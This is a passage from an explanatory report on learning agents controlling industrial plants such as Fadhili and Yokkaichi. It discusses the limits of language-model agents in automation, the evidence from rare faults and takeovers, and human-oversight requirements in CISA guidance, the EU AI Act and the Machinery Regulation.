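In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated agents were controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. In this process, a liquid containing amines absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas. Steam then drives these gases out of the liquid so the plant can reuse it. The agents use the same algorithm as the agent at Yokkaichi.

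Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator, evaluated them and connected them to the plant's existing control system to use its safety functions. It introduced them in three phases, each covering more of the unit, until they controlled the core process. At Yokkaichi, by contrast, the agent worked with the same two valves throughout and gained more authority over them. A plant can expand an agent's area, its authority or both, but expanding one at a time makes it easier to find the cause of a problem. Yokogawa does not say whether the operators at Fadhili first entered the agents' recommendations by hand, or how they can take back control.

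Initial results show 10 to 15 percent lower amine and steam use, around 5 percent lower power use, and a "significant decrease" in manual intervention. The detailed evaluation was still under way when these figures were announced.

Taking back control is also more complicated when a plant uses several agents. Agents that trained together may depend on each other's actions. If an operator takes over one section, the other agents will have to run alongside a section that behaves differently from how it did in the simulator. The plant would need to test every combination of agents that an operator might switch off, or require the operator to switch them all off together.

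### Who did what

The table shows who carried out each stage of the cycle. For Fadhili, the division of work before the agents were introduced is inferred from Yokogawa's statement that manual intervention decreased.

| Case | Monitor | Analyse | Plan | Execute | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yokkaichi, before | Control system and operators | Operators | Operators | Operators | Ran the two valves by hand |
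| Yokkaichi, advisory | Agent and operators | Agent, with operators checking | Agent proposed, operators decided | Operators | Entered the accepted settings |
| Yokkaichi, direct | Agent, with operators watching | Agent | Agent | Agent | Could stop the agent; helped to improve the model |
| Google, 2016 | Software and operators | Software | Software proposed, operators vetted | Operators | Carried out the advice |
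| Google, 2018 | Agent, with operators watching | Agent | Agent | Agent, after a local check | Wrote limits; could leave AI control |
| Fadhili, before | Control system and operators | Control system and operators | Control system and operators | Control system and operators | Intervened by hand |
| Fadhili, direct | Agents | Agents | Agents | Agents | Intervened less often; evaluated the results |

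At Yokkaichi and Google, people moved from in the loop to on the loop, giving up planning and execution at the same time. Their largest remaining contribution is to the knowledge the agent works from. At Yokkaichi, people chose the task, built the simulator, designed the reward, set the limits and judged whether the model was ready. Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute, which helped develop the algorithm, calls designing the reward function the key to reinforcement learning.

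### Language models stay outside the loop

None of these agents is a language model. The best overview of language-model agents is *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation*, by Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues (2026). Foundation models are large models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks, and language models are the main kind. The researchers searched four databases in September 2025, screened 2,341 publications and kept 88 that described a working application or case study.

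On a nine-level scale of technology readiness, 66 of the 88 systems (75.0 percent) were rated at levels 4 to 6, which run from laboratory validation to demonstration. Another 14 were at the earlier research levels. Only 8 (9.1 percent) reached levels 7 to 9, and these are not necessarily in daily use, because level 7 includes prototypes.

Most of these systems also do work that leaves the decisions to people. Of the 88, 71 assist users, 36 monitor something, 23 control something and 15 plan (one system can have several purposes). The sample includes power grids, cloud computing and product design as well as factories, so fewer than 23 control an industrial process. The most common limitations are poor evidence that results hold in real conditions, unstable or invented output, scarce data, and the cost and delay of running the models.

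Henkel and colleagues acknowledge that companies may keep working systems confidential, so the 9.1 percent could be too low. The survey also predates the much stronger models of 2026, but these have not obviously changed the roles suppliers give them. In July, Automation World's *Emerson Expands Ovation AI Portfolio with New Intelligent Agents* (2026) reported on agents that Emerson says will help operators resolve issues faster. The ControlRooms agents that Chemical Online covered in September detect and troubleshoot problems for plant staff. In November, Siemens launched an agent for its PCS 7 control system that explains and checks control logic and builds new control modules for engineers.

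None of these announcements describes a language model that changes settings on a running plant by itself. Some company may be doing this without announcing it, but the products on sale are mostly for monitoring, analysis and engineering. TechTarget similarly describes industrial agents as tools that coordinate work, for example by choosing a technician or checking whether a spare part is in stock.

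The Siemens agent deserves more caution than its place outside the loop suggests, because a control module it builds may run for years after an engineer approves it. The agent *little m*, which writes the mathematical models used in process optimisation, has a similar indirect influence. Li (2026) reports that *little m* clearly outperformed general language models on 50 test scenarios, which measured how well it formulated the models but not how a plant would run with them.

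Mansouri, Reuthe and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *AAOSC*, that language models are too inconsistent for direct control in real time. They suggest either keeping a person closely involved or placing the model inside a fixed workflow based on physics and chemistry. At the pace of Google's cooling system, close involvement would bring back the workload its operators wanted to remove. A fixed workflow therefore looks more promising for frequent decisions, and a person's approval for occasional ones.

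### Takeovers, rare faults and withdrawals

The record at Yokkaichi is strong evidence that a learning agent can handle ordinary variation in weather and feed, but much weaker evidence about rare faults. If failures occur at a steady average rate, a period without any is still compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate of up to about three per period. The 35 days alone were therefore compatible with a failure every 12 days, and four years without a failure are still compatible with one every 16 months.

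Individual faults can be much rarer than that. A fault that happens about once every ten years had only a one-in-three chance of occurring in the first four years. If the column has ten such faults, about seven have probably never happened while the agent was in control. The engineers did check how the model responded to past problems in the plant's data, which helps with faults the plant has already had.

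A run without takeovers also can't show how well people take over. In 2022, the operators at Yokkaichi had recent practice because they had been adjusting the valves all day. Someone who joined the shift in 2024 may have had almost none. The companies present the end of manual work as a safety gain because it lowers stress and prevents slips. Both claims are plausible, but they don't account for the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. Operators could practise on the simulator the project already has.

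Failed projects are the hardest to learn about, because suppliers and their customers have little reason to publicise a withdrawal. Some agents may also sit idle, like the refinery optimiser that Boder found. If twenty plants try an agent, eight withdraw it, and three of the successful ones issue press releases, a reader of the press releases sees only successes, although the real success rate is 60 percent. A plant considering an agent should ask the supplier to name customers who stopped using one, and ask those customers what their operators had noticed before they switched it off.

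## What law and official guidance require

At Yokkaichi and in Google's data centres, the companies themselves chose the agent's limits and the ways to stop it. There is now official guidance on these choices for critical infrastructure such as power and water, but it is voluntary. The European Union has passed binding rules, most of which start to apply only in 2027 or 2028.

### Advice for critical infrastructure

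The main guidance is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA and ASD's ACSC wrote with seven partners in North America, Europe and New Zealand. The agencies don't use the MAPE-K cycle, but their advice fits into it.

| Stage | Main advice |
|---|---|
| Monitor | Log the AI's inputs and outputs under its own identity. Check its output against other sensors or human senses |
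| Analyse | Find out in which states the AI gives wrong results, and how its false alarms compare with real faults |
| Plan | Put recommendations through the plant's change procedure. Keep language models away from safety decisions |
| Execute | Limit direct control by AI without a human in the loop. Keep a way back to conventional or manual control |
| Knowledge | Set safe bounds, points where a person steps in, and thresholds for returning to non-AI control |

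The advice on false alarms matters because even a low error rate can make most alarms false. If an agent checks the methanol column every five minutes and wrongly reports a fault in 1 percent of checks, it raises about 86 false alarms a month. With two real faults a month, an operator who dismissed every alarm would be right 98 percent of the time.

CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that when AI acts on control directly, problems can escalate before operators notice. Where AI changes the control logic, they recommend using safety thresholds, other sensors or changes of state to trigger human involvement. On the column, the agent might have to stop and ask when the pressure rises above a set value, when readings from two neighbouring trays conflict, or when the unit goes from normal running to start-up.

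They also recommend thresholds for going back to non-AI control, but give no method for spacing these from the thresholds that alert a person. The alert has to come first, early enough to leave the person time to respond. In the earlier pressure example, a monitor that checks every ten seconds hands over to a simple controller at about 1.38 bar. If the pressure can rise by 0.02 bar a minute and the operator needs ten minutes, the alert has to come at 1.18 bar, slightly above the normal 1.10. With a monitor that checks every five minutes, the handover is at 1.28 bar and the alert would have to come at 1.08. Since that is below normal pressure, the alert would always be on, and the plant would have to do without the operator's step or buy a faster monitor.

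The agencies' warning about language models applies mainly to the plan stage, but one of their reasons, that models can give operators false information, also applies to diagnosis.

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise that contracts require suppliers to disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, and give the operator control over when AI features are switched off. A plant can negotiate these terms more easily before it buys the agent than after an incident.

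### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems. The provider, usually the supplier, must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
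- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The provider either builds in the necessary measures or specifies measures for the deployer, the company that uses the system. According to *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, deployers must also give overseers enough training, authority and support. The phone calls at Yokkaichi suggest that formal authority is not enough.

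The duty on automation bias is the weakest of the five. A supplier could try to meet it with a warning in the manual, but the Berlin experiments suggest that simulator sessions in which the aid fails would reduce the bias more.

Two other items, reversing an agent's action and stopping the agent, need adapting for a process plant. Reversing a set point doesn't recover spoiled product, and the PID loops keep running after the agent stops. The stop button therefore has to start a tested fallback as well as stop the agent.

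### Which industrial systems are high-risk

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has two routes into its high-risk class. One is Annex III, which covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. An agent that protects a power grid from overvoltage would probably count. Annex III does not list refineries or chemical plants.

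The other route is through Annex I, which lists EU product laws, including those on pressure equipment and on equipment for explosive atmospheres. AI is high-risk under this route if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an independent assessment. A learning system sold to protect a reboiler from excess pressure might qualify.

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the term "safety component". The term no longer covers AI that has no safety role and is used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, automation or convenience, unless its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

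An agent that trims steam use on the methanol column is an optimiser, but whether its failure would endanger anybody depends on the interlocks. If engineers are allowed to assume that the interlocks work, most well-protected plants can keep their agents outside the high-risk class. If not, almost any agent that can overheat a column of flammable liquid might be a safety component. The first reading rewards good independent protection, but it would leave many of the agents described so far outside Article 14.

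### Dates in force in December 2026

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also postponed the high-risk rules because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. The table combines its dates with those for machinery.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Companies must support their staff's AI literacy | 2 February 2025 |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| Article 14 for Annex III systems, including critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
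| Article 14 for AI in products under Annex I, Section A | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk AI requirements within machinery law | By 2 August 2028 |

Article 14 therefore binds nobody yet. The literacy duty does apply, but since July companies have only had to take measures that support a sufficient level of knowledge, rather than ensure it.

The high-risk rules will cover a privately operated system already in service on the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An agent that a power company installs in 2026 could therefore run for a decade without coming under Article 14. Whether the rules come to cover an agent that retrains every day, like the one Luo and colleagues tested, will depend largely on whether retraining counts as a significant design change.

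### Machines that learn and machines that move

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. It covers powered assemblies with moving parts, such as compressors and robots, but not a distillation column as such. Several of its requirements concern "self-evolving behaviour", a term missing from its list of definitions. The term clearly covers a machine that keeps learning in use, but it is less clear whether it covers a neural network whose training ended before it was sold.

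A machine with such behaviour must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while it is learning. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that could foreseeably arise as the behaviour evolves. Where software performs a safety function, the machine must record data on its safety decisions and keep the data for a year. These records are meant to show authorities that the machine complies, so a plant that wants to learn from its overrides should keep its own records.

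The rules on ergonomics are unusually close to the laboratory evidence. Under them, designers should avoid machine-paced work and monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine should also tell operators what it is going to do and why. A design that relies on an operator watching an uneventful screen all night would be hard to reconcile with these rules.

For autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless loader, the regulation describes a supervisor who watches from a distance, though not necessarily all the time. The supervisor receives information and alerts, and may stop the machine, start it or send it to a safe position. These commands may work only when the supervisor can see the working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are operating. If the supervisory function is off, the machine must not be able to run.

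This is a narrow form of human on the loop. The supervisor cannot steer around an obstacle, and the machine must perform its safety functions by itself, even when under the supervisor's command. It must work inside a protected enclosure, detect people and obstacles, or both. This is sensible because a remote supervisor may notice an alert too late to prevent a collision.

Machinery was also due to come under the AI Act's high-risk requirements, but the Omnibus removed that overlap. The European Commission must now write equivalent requirements into machinery law. EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, says in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that this change reorganises the obligations without removing them, but that its effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

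### Missing standards

EU laws of this kind set goals and leave the technical detail to standards. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that a company that follows an officially published AI Act standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding duty. Without such a standard, the company has to show for itself that it complies.

A review of about 670 existing machinery standards was nearly complete in April, according to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). The Commission planned to restrict its recognition of standards that did not cover new requirements such as AI safety. EN 50742, a new standard due in October, covers protection against tampering and data corruption, not human oversight. In August, EUROGIP reported that no harmonised machinery standards for AI were available yet. Once there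 are standards recognised under the AI Act, manufacturers may use those until the machinery standards are available.

In 2024, ISO and IEC published a technical report on AI in functional safety (TR 5469) and a specification on the controllability of automated AI systems (TS 8200). Both can help engineers, but following them does not create a presumption of compliance with EU law. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has published a guide to Article 14, *Human oversight guideline*, based on the 2024 text of the Act. CISA and ASD's ACSC say that international AI standards mostly suit office computing, not physical equipment.

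The gap matters most for learning software that performs safety functions, because from January 2027 the Machinery Regulation requires an independent body to assess it. Industry associations asked to postpone this requirement until at least two years after the Commission's guide had settled the topic. The European trade union confederation ETUC opposed them, and the Omnibus left the requirement in place. People's safety depends on these systems, so they should have an outside check even though, as industry fairly complains, assessors will start without agreed criteria.

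### An override that nobody can use in time

If a learning agent had controlled the shunt reactors in Spain during the blackout, even a stop button would not have given operators effective oversight. The voltage climbed for less than a minute before the first major trip, which was too short for any operator to judge whether to press it.

A strict reading of Article 14 might rule out such an agent, because nobody could realistically override its individual actions. That would be a bad result if it kept the slow manual switching that investigators want to replace. The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" allows a better reading, and the oversight measures must also suit the system's autonomy and context of use. Under that reading, operators could decide in the morning whether to put the agent into service, engineers could limit what it may switch, and pressing stop could hand the reactors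 to a simpler automatic controller. Regulators have not yet had to decide whether such measures are enough.

Rate limits like those in the methanol column's envelope can make an override useful against an agent's own mistakes. They would not help on the grid, because slowing the agent would make it respond too late.

The Machinery Regulation deals with this problem more directly by waiving the emergency stop where the device would not lessen the risk, for example because it would not shorten the stopping time. Any emergency stop must back up other safeguards, not replace them. The Commission should keep this distinction when it carries Article 14 over into machinery law. A designer who can show that no person could react in time should have to prove that the machine is safe without human intervention, rather than add a button just to comply.

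### Responsibility without control

The most serious criticism of oversight duties is that they can make a person take the blame without giving them control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. For example, a night-shift operator may have a stop button but only six minutes to act, while relying on a false thermometer reading. After an accident, the company can point out that somebody was in charge and did not press the button.

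Safety engineers already expect some of these failures. When they count an operator's response as a safeguard, they usually assume it will fail at least one time in ten. If a plant relies on its operators to catch 30 dangerous actions over an agent's lifetime, it should expect three or more misses on average, however conscientious the staff. Those misses result from the design, and blaming whoever was on shift won't prevent more of them.

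Defenders of the rules can reply that most of these duties fall on people other than the operator, long before an accident. Article 14 largely covers what the provider builds and what the deployer receives. The European Union's machinery rules go further by requiring that reasonably foreseeable human errors not lead to hazardous situations. Manufacturers must first remove hazards, then add protective measures, and only then rely on warnings and training. A manufacturer could not easily defend a dangerous design by arguing that the operator should have been more alert. CISA and ASD's ACSC likewise want companies to settle roles and responsibilities before an incident, although they state that "humans are responsible for functional safety" without specifying which humans.

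The reply convincingly describes what the laws require, but it is a weaker guide to what operators can rely on in December 2026, when Article 14 does not yet apply and many optimising agents may never come under it. The simulator tests suggested earlier, in which the agent sometimes misbehaves, can also show whether overseers can control it, provided that crews have the same screens, staffing and authority as on shift. If crews stop the agent in time in only three trials out of ten, the plant needs some other form of protection, and a manager who leaves the agent running anyway should be held responsible for the result.
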